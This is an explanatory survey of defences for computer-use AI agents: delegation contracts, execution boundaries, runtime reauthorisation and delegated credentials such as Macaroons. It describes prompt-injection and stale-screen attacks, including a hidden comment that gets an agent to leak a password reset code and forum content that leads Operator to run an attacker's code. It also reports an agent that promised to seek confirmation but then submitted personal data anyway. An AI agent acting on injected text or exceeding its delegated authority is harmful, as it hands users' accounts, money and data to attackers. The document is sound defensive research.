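# Secure design of computer-use agents: delegation contracts, execution boundaries and runtime reauthorisation

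## How computer-use agents come to misuse authority

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer's screens, commands and tools to do tasks for a user. A person types a request, such as booking a table or filing an expense claim, and the agent opens the programs, reads what they display, and clicks and types until the job is finished. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models that work this way. To do these tasks, the agent needs authority, meaning the resources it may reach and the effects it may produce. It might have access to a mailbox, a folder of files, or a browser already logged in to the user's bank. The agent can then do nearly everything its user can do, but it chooses its next step partly from text that strangers wrote.

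Researchers have proposed three structural defences. A delegation contract records the terms of the user's request outside the model, where software enforces them. An execution boundary is a point where software can inspect an agent's action and refuse it before it affects the outside world. Runtime reauthorisation checks again, while the task runs, that an action is still allowed. Each responds to a particular weakness in how these agents see, decide and act.

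### A click has no fixed meaning

The agent works in a loop. Software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of earlier steps. The model replies with an action, and the software performs it on the computer and sends back a new screenshot. The loop ends when the model replies in plain text without requesting another action. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current guide for developers, a typical action consists of a mouse button's name and two coordinates, measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. OpenAI's developer guide and Google's *Computer Use* describe the same arrangement. When Anthropic released its first version in October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison called coordinates the most important new feature, because earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably point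 at a spot in a picture.

A click sent as two coordinates doesn't record which control the model meant to press. The model may have chosen a spot because a button there read "Save", but the operating system delivers the click to whatever occupies that pixel when it arrives. Typing is even less specific, because Anthropic's typing action has no target and the text goes wherever the keyboard focus is.

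This matters mainly because there is a delay between the agent's screenshot and its click, during which adverts load, notifications appear and prices refresh. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay on ten tasks from OSWorld, a common test set of desktop work, using Claude Opus 4.6. The mean was 6.51 seconds, and the range was 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks on one virtual machine are a small sample. Faster models will shorten the delay but not eliminate it, because the model has to process the screenshot before it can respond.

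Programmers have an old name for this kind of fault, "time of check to time of use". In the classic case a program checks that it may open the file with a certain name, and then opens the file with that name, and in between somebody has made the name point to a different file. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, carry the idea over to web pages. Write *s_c* for the state of the page when the agent looks, *s_u* for its state when the action lands, and Bind(*a*, *s*) for the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The fault occurs when

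*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

The page has changed, and the same action now refers to something else. Operating systems partly solve this problem for files by letting a program obtain a handle to the file early and use it for all later operations. The web has no equivalent. Jiang and colleagues point out that no standard mechanism lets an outside program freeze a page while the program decides what to do.

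In tests of ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, every agent failed on at least one kind of page change. Agents that click by coordinates failed when the layout shifted, so a click meant for an article could land on a subscription prompt. Agents that select an element through the page's underlying structure often survived those shifts, because the reference still led to the right button or to nothing. But they also failed when the button stayed in place and the facts around it changed. In one such test, the instruction was to buy a ticket at $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had looked. More accurate clicking would not prevent this failure, because the agent already presses the button it intended to press.

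Current interfaces let an agent do more on the basis of a single screenshot. Anthropic's models can return a click, some typing and a request for a fresh screenshot in one batch. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write a short program to operate the interface, and that program may contain loops and conditions. Both approaches save time, but a later action may depend on a screenshot taken before the first one unless the screen is checked again in between. OpenAI's own sample code guards against this by testing whether a click falls inside the permitted control, then repeating the test immediately before clicking, with a comment that the page may have changed after approval.

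### Whose words, and whose authority

A page can also change what the agent tries to do. Prompt injection is text or images, placed in content the agent reads, that cause it to follow someone else's instructions. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it consult a calendar and recent emails. During its research, the agent reads a malicious comment that leads it to send a password reset code from the user's Gmail to a hostile website.

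Ordinary software keeps its instructions apart from the data it handles, but an agent's model takes in both together, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. The model works out its next step from the mixture. Vendors train their models to resist instructions that appear in the data, as Anthropic does with Claude. Anthropic also runs classifiers over screenshots to catch these instructions, but still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in content "even when they conflict with your instructions". It advises keeping the agent away from sensitive data and actions, as it did in the 2024 documentation that Willison quoted at launch.

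Prompt injection lets an outsider influence what an agent does. The best account of why that influence is worth having long predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, the program that translated users' code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

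Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its owner, and had no way to specify which one to use. No line of code was faulty. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon met programs that needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and permit the holder to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler writes the file using that token, not its authority over its own directory.

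*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces confused deputies to ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when its requests succeed because of the account or session it runs in, without the program having to specify which permission it is using. An agent in a logged-in browser acts almost entirely on ambient authority. The bank's website receives a valid session cookie and a click, and cannot tell whose instructions led to the click. The agent is more exposed than Hardy's compiler in one respect, because it may follow instructions from anyone whose words reach the screen, whereas the compiler took file names only from the person running it.

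Two principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) are directly relevant to the misuse of authority. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Security engineers have accepted both principles for half a century, but they are awkward to apply to computer-use agents.

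Zhou and Zhang explain why least privilege and complete mediation are hard to apply to agents. Least privilege requires knowing what a task needs, but an agent often discovers this only midway. For example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records could process them on the local machine or send them to a hosted service. The report may be the same either way, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another company. Complete mediation is difficult because one action by the agent may cause effects in several tools and services, and a check on the action alone misses some of them. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish access to a tool from a grant or an approval. A grant is the part of the user's authority that the agent receives for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive action or widens the grant.

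### Microsoft's tests of Operator

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (July 2025), Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested these concerns on Operator, OpenAI's commercial web-browsing agent. They acted as a red team, attacking the agent as an adversary would to find faults. They assumed an attacker who controls web pages, files or other content that the agent reads, but cannot tamper with the model or its platform. The agent works inside the user's session, with login cookies and persistent memory, and nobody has to log in again between tasks.

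They sort what they found into seven classes of risk:

- deceptive interfaces, where the screen and its real function differ;
- code execution that emerges from a chain of harmless-looking steps;
- exposure of the model's intermediate reasoning;
- evasion of the confirmation prompts meant to bring in a human;
- indirect prompt injection;
- confusion between the user's actions and the agent's, together with delegation that outruns what the user intended;
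- harmful content, such as repeated misinformation or private data in the wrong place.

Most of the evidence comes from three case studies. In one, the researchers asked Operator to open a blog and summarise the latest post, but its click submitted a simulated payment on a different site, inside a logged-in session and without any request for confirmation. In server logs, the click would have been indistinguishable from the user's own. Jones and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the agent looking at the screen and acting. By their description, however, the visible button and the real target differed from the start, so nothing on the page had to change during that gap. Checking the same pixels again would therefore not have revealed the problem.

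In the most serious result, content on a web forum led Operator through a series of plausible steps to run an attacker's code inside its container, the isolated environment where it worked. The remaining case study, on leaked reasoning, is weaker evidence because the researchers had themselves altered the logging code to write the agent's intermediate plans to a file the user could read. In a smaller test that is more relevant to authority, an agent stated that it would first need confirmation, but then filled in a web form with a name and phone number from a local file and sometimes submitted it.

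The paper gives no success rates or numbers of trials for these scenarios, so it shows that the failures can happen but not how often. Jones and colleagues write that the same classes of vulnerability were "consistently reproducible" on a range of internal deployments with different tools and models, but outsiders cannot check this claim because the details of those systems are confidential. The independent tests by Jiang and colleagues give the claim some support, but only on stale screens.

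After the team disclosed its findings, OpenAI strengthened Operator's isolation, blocked access to sensitive file locations, filtered some kinds of file creation and restricted where reasoning traces could go. OpenAI had launched Operator as a research preview in January 2025 and later folded it into ChatGPT agent, according to a July note on the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025). It has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too and now directs people to ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser. OpenAI is also discontinuing Atlas, a separate browser with an agent mode, and gives its shutdown date as August 9, 2026 in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

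The case studies describe a system that no longer exists, so they are not a verdict on OpenAI's present products. However, the exposure has grown in one respect. Operator had its own browser, whereas the desktop version of ChatGPT Work, introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), can click, type and move files across the user's own applications. As a safeguard, OpenAI has added a model that reviews important actions involving connected tools before they happen.

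### Three root causes and six principles

Jones and colleagues argue that fixing such faults one at a time will not be enough, because they share three architectural causes. Agents treat what they perceive as true without checking its integrity. The model infers the scope of a delegation from the prompt, when binding terms should set it. Planning, output and real effects also share the same surfaces, such as text editors and developer tools, so an agent can carry out an action in the same operation as writing down a thought.

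In response they propose six design principles, each matched to some of the seven risks.

| Principle | What it requires | Risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive handling of reasoning | Treat reasoning traces as privileged data; restrict or redact them | Exposed reasoning, harmful content |
| Delegation verification | Tie every action with side effects, cryptographically, to the user's explicit intent | Over-delegation, code execution, evaded confirmation |
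| Input provenance and trust boundaries | Isolate and authenticate pages, file paths and screenshots | Deceptive interfaces, prompt injection |
| Context-aware gating | Judge high-impact actions by their risk in context as well as by the model's confidence | Deceptive interfaces, evaded confirmation |
| Runtime planning audits | Keep intermediate plans open to inspection during the task | Code execution, exposed reasoning |
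| Ephemeral execution | Run each task in a short-lived session with strict limits on memory and system calls | Over-delegation, code execution |

All six are proposals that Jones and colleagues did not build into an agent, and they did not measure what the proposals would prevent or what drawbacks they would have. Some are much closer to working code than others. Short-lived sessions are a familiar technique, but delegation verification is much harder than its one-line description suggests. A digital signature can show that a user agreed to a recorded statement, but cryptography cannot establish whether a particular click carries out that statement. The gating principle is also in tension with the paper's insistence that enforcement be deterministic and sit outside the model, because it is not obvious how a fixed rule would assess risk in context.

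### The invoice task

A simple example helps distinguish the three causes. A user asks an agent to find a supplier's invoice in the mailbox, pay up to $500 to the account on file, and save the receipt. The agent works in a browser with the user's mail and bank sessions open. The request limits the amount and the payee, but the bank has no record of either limit. Its website will accept any payment the user could make, so only the model's interpretation of the request keeps the agent within those limits.

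Suppose the invoice is for $480 and the bank's page lists recent payees, with the supplier in the top row. After the agent takes a screenshot but before it clicks, the page refreshes and a different payee moves to the top. The agent clicks the original position and selects the wrong account. This failure, unverified perception, doesn't require an attacker. An agent that selected the payee by its element on the page would avoid this error, but it could still confirm a payment of $840 if the amount due changed after the agent read it.

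Delegation inferred from the prompt fails differently. The mailbox also holds a message, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details. The model treats these as useful information about the task, and the agent sends the $480 to the new account. This can happen even if the message contains no command. The invoice is genuine and the payment is under the ceiling, so a check on the amount alone would allow it. The error is that the agent let an email change which account to pay, which the user had already decided. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, information may inform a decision without carrying any authority to change what the user granted. Here, no software outside the model holds a record of the grant, so the new account number cannot be checked against it.

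The shared surfaces can expose data even when the payment goes through correctly. To keep track of its progress, the agent types the invoice number and account details into an open notes document. The document saves every keystroke and is in a folder that the user shares with outside contractors. The agent wrote the notes as part of its planning, but the contractors can now read the account details. A guard on the bank's payment button would not detect the leak, because it happened through a text editor.

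## Writing the terms of a delegation

In the invoice task, the user's limits on payee and amount existed only in a sentence that the model had read. A delegation contract puts those limits in a record outside the model, and software checks every action against the record before allowing it. This check is easy to program, but deciding what the record should contain and who should write it is much harder.

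### The contract for the invoice task

A delegation contract has to identify the person who delegates, the agent that receives the authority, and the task. It then lists the operations the agent may perform, with the resources, recipients and amounts allowed for each, and sets a time limit. It should also settle when the agent must return to the user for a fresh decision. For the invoice task, it might look like this:

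```
from:       the account holder
to:         this agent, in this session
task:       pay the supplier's current invoice
allow       read_mail      if sender = supplier's saved address
allow       send_payment   if payee = supplier's saved account
                           and amount <= $500
allow       save_file      if folder = Receipts
limit:      one payment
expires:    18:00 today
ask again:  before changing any term above
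otherwise:  refuse
```

Suppose the agent finds a genuine invoice for $480 and requests a payment of that amount to the saved account. The software checks the amount and payee against the rule for payments. Both conditions hold, the agent has made no earlier payment and the deadline has not passed, so the software sends the request to the bank. Now suppose the agent has read the message with new bank details and requests a payment of $480 to the new account. The amount is within the limit but the payee does not match, so the software refuses without having to recognise the message as a fraud. If the supplier really has changed banks, the agent can ask the user to change the payee, and the user's approval widens the grant.

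Much existing software checks less than this. OAuth, the standard that lets one program act in a user's account on another service without the password, grants permissions called scopes, such as listing contacts or starting transfers. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out, a scope covers the operation but not its details, so permission to start transfers extends to every payee and amount. Similarly, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that common frameworks for building agents, by default, treat giving an agent a tool as authorising what it does with the tool. A review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), adds two limits that the invoice contract lacks, one on how much data a tool returns to the model and one on how much authority the agent may pass to a helper agent.

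The line allowing one payment is harder for the software to enforce than the others because it requires a record of earlier requests in the session. If the software checked only the values in each request, an agent could pay $480 five times and satisfy the contract each time. A signed credential could carry all these terms to the bank, but only after someone has written them.

### Terms written by a model for each task

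Few people would write a dozen lines of policy to pay one bill. A model could instead write the contract from the user's request, provided that it reads nothing an attacker could have written. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system built at Google that takes this approach. Its policy-writing model receives the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and "trusted context", which is information a developer has judged safe from tampering by outsiders. In the Linux prototype, the trusted context included the date, email addresses, and file and folder names, but not the text of emails.

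For each command, the model writes whether the agent may use it, a pattern that its arguments must match, and a reason in plain English. For a request to answer urgent work emails for a user called Alice, the policy allowed her agent to send mail only from her account, only to workplace addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it prohibited deletion. Ordinary code then checks each proposed command against the patterns and returns the reason for any refusal, so that the agent can try something else. Such policies can also block legitimate replies. The subject-line rule, for example, would reject an answer to an urgent email headed "server down".

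On 20 file and email tasks, averaged over five trials, the agent completed 14.0 with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that banned every change. Conseca therefore reduced task completion about as much as the ban on deletion, and it could also stop misuse that the ban let through. When Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one that told the agent to do what urgent emails requested. This is encouraging, but a single planted email is not enough to measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal.

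*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the contract change during the task and checks the changes mechanically. A model reads the request and the list of tools, then writes a policy of rules that allow or forbid each tool under conditions on its arguments. Before every tool call, software applies the forbidding rules, then the allowing rules, and refuses any call that matches neither. After the call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. It does this without seeing the call's result, which could contain hostile text. The model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides an update might be needed.

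An SMT solver, a program that settles whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the two policies. Write *A(P)* for the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P′* takes effect immediately if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*,

which means that it allows nothing the old one refused. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. In the example that Shi and colleagues use, a user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in an email. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The email turns out to request a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs an expansion. Once it has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to messages sent to that name. If a hostile email then leads the model to propose sending mail to a stranger, the solver classifies this as an expansion and the approver can reject it.

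AgentDojo is a widely used test with 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, into which researchers plant hostile instructions. With Progent, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 1.0%, down from 39.9% without it. On another test, ASB, it fell to 3.9%, down from 70.3%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on both. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the results mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote and revised policies. Its first policy, without any revisions, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Manual review reduced it to 0%, but that result assumes a reviewer who would reject any malicious recipient.

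The solver guarantees, as no test score could, that permissions cannot grow without approval, even if an attacker fully controls the policy-writing model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had objected that hostile tool results might lead Progent's updates to relax its constraints, and the solver now detects this. But narrowing a policy can also go wrong. If the first policy for the invoice task allowed payments under $500 to any payee, the message with new bank details could lead the model to restrict payments to the attacker's account. The solver would accept the change because the old policy already allowed that payment, so the protection it provides depends on the quality of the first policy and later approvals.

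### Terms written in advance by developers

Progent checks tool calls with named arguments, but Shi and colleagues say it cannot yet handle agents that click on graphical interfaces, which is a serious gap for computer-use agents. CSAgent, the system Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, covers clicks, commands and tool calls. They also object to writing policies while the agent works, citing a 1.94-fold slowdown for Progent on AgentDojo. When they had a model repeatedly write policies for the same function with its randomness set to zero, the policies were only about 0.76 similar on a scale where 1 means identical.

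In CSAgent, an application's developers write the policies before release, usually with help from a model that reads the documentation. They file each policy under a function and a likely purpose, because one function can need different terms for different purposes. For example, an agent clearing out temporary files may delete only old files in a temporary folder, while an agent removing a particular file may delete it only if the user named it. For applications with a graphical interface, a model finds the code that runs when someone presses each control, and an analysis program traces what that code does.

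When a request arrives, a model matches it to the listed purposes and extracts values such as recipients. The developers of a bank's app can therefore write a rule that refers to a user's limit without knowing that it is $500, because the model takes the amount from the request. When the agent clicks, a service in the operating system looks up the control at those coordinates and the function it triggers, then checks the function's policy against the current values. CSAgent needs the application's source code, and Gong and colleagues built their prototype for Android apps whose source code is public.

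CSAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.18% to 1.97%. The rates were 0.11% and 1.21% in tests of command-line and Android agents, but there the researchers only paired user requests with actions that did not fit them. Gong and colleagues' headline defence rate, above 99.36%, comes from a geometric mean of the three attack rates, which gives great weight to the smallest. They also prove that CSAgent never executes an unsafe operation. However, for most sensitive functions they define "safe" as satisfying the policy, so the proof shows that the software enforces the policy, not that the policy is right.

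The average loss of utility was 9.33%, but it also varied widely. On AgentDojo under attack, the share of the user's tasks completed fell from 53.75% to 35.48%, and in the chat tasks from 64.76% to 18.10%. Gong and colleagues had classed email and web pages as untrusted, so CSAgent blocked many legitimate actions that depended on them. They also ended each task at the first refusal, when a real user might have stepped in. CSAgent added 6.83% to running time on average, but 48.46% on AgentDojo.

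### Terms written by users

A user knows better than any developer what the agent should be allowed to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether this knowledge leads to better rules. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

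One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Their rules then applied for the whole day.

| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent |
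|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| User-written rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

The first two groups completed 94.1% and 96.9% of the required actions. Completion stayed high with user-written rules, but those rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the larger difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but once Yan counted the time spent writing them, the time saved over approving every action was too small to be reliable.

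The participants mostly chose "ask" instead of setting a rule, doing so 114 times out of 140. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, a person had approved 133 at a prompt. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not have known in advance what "never" would block, and keeping the decision open must have seemed prudent.

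In the automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. It also referred three required actions, so software that refused all ten referrals would have blocked those along with the overreach. Nobody in the experiment stood to lose money or data, and the four categories were very coarse, so people might write firmer rules about their own bank accounts. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample gave a similar result.

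### Permissions that follow a plan

An agent's own plan is another possible source of terms. In MiniScope, a system from Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, the agent submits a list of intended tool calls and software calculates the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. This takes some calculation because scopes overlap: 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar's interface can run under more than one. Let *x_v* be 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

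Σ cost(*v*) · *x_v*

on the condition that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits, so broad scopes are expensive. The user approves the set, and software that holds the user's real credentials checks each call against it. If the plan changes, the solver keeps the existing scopes and finds the cheapest addition.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an agent with read-only access to a mailbox is about to answer an email. The email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user for full access to the mailbox, an unusual requirement for a reply, and the user can refuse. The calculation and checks add only 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate of confirmation requests ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the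 type of user.

MiniScope does not guarantee protection against misuse within a scope that the user has granted. In the invoice task, a scope for payments would cover the fraudulent account as well as the real one. The smallest set of permissions for a plan may also exceed what the task needs, because the plan comes from an agent that may already have read hostile text. The smallest set may not be unique either. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose a set, without discussing whether another set would do equally well.

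*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plans in more detail. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a model writes the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for the arguments of each. If the agent departs from the sequence, the system allows new calls that only read data. A second model judges whether calls that change data or contact somebody else fit the user's intention, and the system refers any that don't to the user. Another component removes hostile instructions from the agent's memory. Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running on GPT-4o mini and measured the results on AgentDojo.

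| Configuration | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan | 43.22% | 2.14% |
| Plan revised during the task | 58.48% | 5.41% |
| Revised plan and cleaned memory | 57.29% | 1.35% |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented about a third of the useful work. Allowing the plan to be revised restored most of that work but let some attacks succeed again. DRIFT used about 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as the unprotected agent. Progent used slightly more in the same comparison, and 9.4% of attacks against it succeeded, compared with the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues measured with GPT-4o. The results probably depend heavily on which model writes the policy.

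Two of DRIFT's choices are questionable. It treats reading as harmless, but Yan counted reading private messages and bank transactions as overreach, and most people would agree. It also lets a model decide on risky departures, so unlike Progent, it does not guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval.

### Steps the agent discovers too late

In all these systems, somebody has to set the terms before the agent learns what the task involves. The invoice contract lets the agent read mail only from the supplier's saved address, so the agent will never find the bill if the supplier has begun to use an invoicing service. If the supplier really has moved its account, the contract blocks a payment that the user wants. Looser rules about senders and payees would solve both problems but also let the fraudulent message succeed.

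AgentDojo largely does not test this difficulty. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts. The paper introduces a harder benchmark, also called AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice the AgentDojo average. Every task includes at least one useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first. Almost all of the ten defences tested were either too weak or blocked too much legitimate work. Progent completed far fewer tasks than it had on AgentDojo, because accurate policies are harder to write when the agent has more tools. DRIFT, which has the same lead author as *AgentDyn*, achieved the best balance between security and usefulness, but the paper still describes every defence's results as poor.

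These tests used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are now far behind the best. A stronger model should write better first policies and choose fewer absurd patterns, but those first policies still cannot draw on the contents of an email that nobody has opened.

How much this matters depends on what the request leaves open. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks on this basis. The request specifies everything in 18 tasks, leaves some values open in 30, and leaves open which actions to take in 12.

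Where only a value is missing, the contract can specify a source for it, provided a trustworthy one exists. In the invoice contract, "the supplier's saved account" refers to the bank's own list of payees, so the user need not type a number. Zhou and Zhang give the similar example of a trusted directory that identifies the authorised recipient. *Beyond OAuth* takes a related approach, deriving the exact operations and values that a request implies. Its system, PAuth, admitted every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call on AgentDojo and on a separate deployment of the agent OpenClaw, but AgentDojo's requests mostly determine the agent's steps in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

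When the actions have not been decided yet, the contract can set an outer limit and leave the details for later. In CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a model predicts, before it sees any of the project's files, what authority the whole task will need. Software turns the prediction into an outer limit, and helper agents receive narrower grants within it. The limit restricts the damage a bad decision can do, but it has to be broad enough to allow steps that nobody has foreseen. A plan could also include alternative branches from the start, provided untrusted text cannot influence which one the agent takes.

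The remaining option is to ask the user when the agent needs more authority. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo required approval, but AgentDojo's tasks rarely change course. Open-ended work would almost certainly produce more requests, and Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach put to them, depending on the group.

All of these measures fail for some requests. Conseca stopped the agent from following the planted email's instruction in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Because that request let anyone who could send an email marked urgent choose the agent's actions, the policy permitted the forwarding, and the software enforced the policy correctly.

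## Making the terms binding through credentials

The software that enforces a delegation contract usually runs beside the agent, and the bank knows nothing about it. A single route around that software, such as a browser already logged in to the bank, lets the agent bypass the whole contract. For the bank to enforce the terms, the credential that the agent presents there has to carry them.

### What a shared login hides

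An agent that logs in to a service as its user has all the user's authority there, and the service's records cannot show which of them acted. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, traces the problem to OAuth's assumptions that a person is present to give consent and that one program calls one service. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged to agents end up either letting the agent replay the user's token or giving it a fixed key with very broad access, and in both cases nobody can later hold the right party to account.

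Mistaking an agent for its user can cause harm even without an attacker. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as the doctor and opens every record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the credentials had identified a text-only agent, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

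South and colleagues want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. Their design uses three tokens and builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login system that extends OAuth. The user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login. An agent ID token describes the agent and can list its limitations. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can state the permitted scope, an expiry time and an address where services can check whether the token has been revoked. In the invoice task, the bank itself could refuse a payment above $500, and its records would show that an agent had requested it.

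Two protocols now in use are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. According to Zhou and Zhang, both standardise authentication and a coarse set of scopes, but neither ties authority to particular operations. Limits can therefore be lost when software turns a policy into a credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential only grants permission to send mail. The mail service would find the credential valid and deliver the summary even if the agent addressed it to Bob.

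A further obstacle for computer-use agents is that they click on pages built for people, which accept a session cookie but not a delegation token. The bank will not apply the limits a user has signed until it either opens a restricted session for agents or offers a separate interface that accepts the token.

### Narrowing a token with a hash chain

If the bank does accept tokens, the user, or software acting for the user, needs a way to narrow a broad token to the invoice task, preferably without contacting the bank each time. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token at Google, called a Macaroon, that allows this. Its holder can add restrictions, known as caveats, but cannot remove them.

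The method relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short tag. Anyone with the key can recompute the tag, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the tag to the key. The bank picks an identifier *n* for the token and computes the first tag with its own secret key *K*. Each added caveat *c_i* then produces a new tag, with the previous tag serving as the key:

*σ₀* = HMAC(*K*, *n*)

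*σ_i* = HMAC(*σ_{i−1}*, *c_i*)

For the invoice task, the chain might run as follows:

```
σ0 = HMAC(K,  n)
σ1 = HMAC(σ0, "operation = send_payment")
σ2 = HMAC(σ1, "payee = supplier's saved account")
σ3 = HMAC(σ2, "amount <= $500")
σ4 = HMAC(σ3, "time < 18:00 today")
```

The agent receives the identifier, the four caveats and *σ₄*, but none of the earlier tags. When it requests a payment, the bank starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the last tag with the one it received. If they match, the bank tests the request against every caveat, so it refuses a payment to the account in the fraudulent message even though the token is genuine.

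Now suppose the message leads the agent to delete the payee caveat. To make a valid token without it, the agent would have to start from *σ₁* and hash the remaining caveats onto that. It has only *σ₄*, so it would have to run HMAC backwards. Adding a caveat that permits $5,000 achieves nothing either, because the bank applies all the caveats together. If *A(m)* is the set of requests that token *m* allows, adding caveat *c* gives

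*A(m + c)* = *A(m)* ∩ {requests that satisfy *c*} ⊆ *A(m)*.

The agent can use the same operation to delegate to a helper. It adds "amount <= $480", computes *σ₅* and passes the result to the helper, without involving the bank. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses Macaroons between agents because older schemes have to contact a central identity server at every step.

The guarantee holds only if whoever narrows the token keeps the wider version out of the agent's reach, because a holder of *σ₁* can leave out the later restrictions. The chain also cannot track how often a token has been used, so the limit of one payment still depends on the bank recording that it has already honoured token *n*. Verification requires *K*, so only the bank, or a service that it trusts with the key, can do it.

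Few services have adopted Macaroons. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, an engineering post from the hosting company Fly.io, describes them as more talked about than implemented. Madden (2024) points out that they can carry the usual OAuth fields as caveats, but lists the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them.

### Custodians that keep the secret

Anyone who steals a Macaroon can use it, within its limits, until it expires. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent no usable credential. Yu and colleagues call the usual practice "authorization by exposure", because developers enable an agent to act by placing a reusable secret within its reach. The user can then lose the whole account to one successful prompt injection. They cite an audit of 17,022 deployed agent skills (packages of instructions and code) that found exploitable and persistent credential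 leaks in 520.

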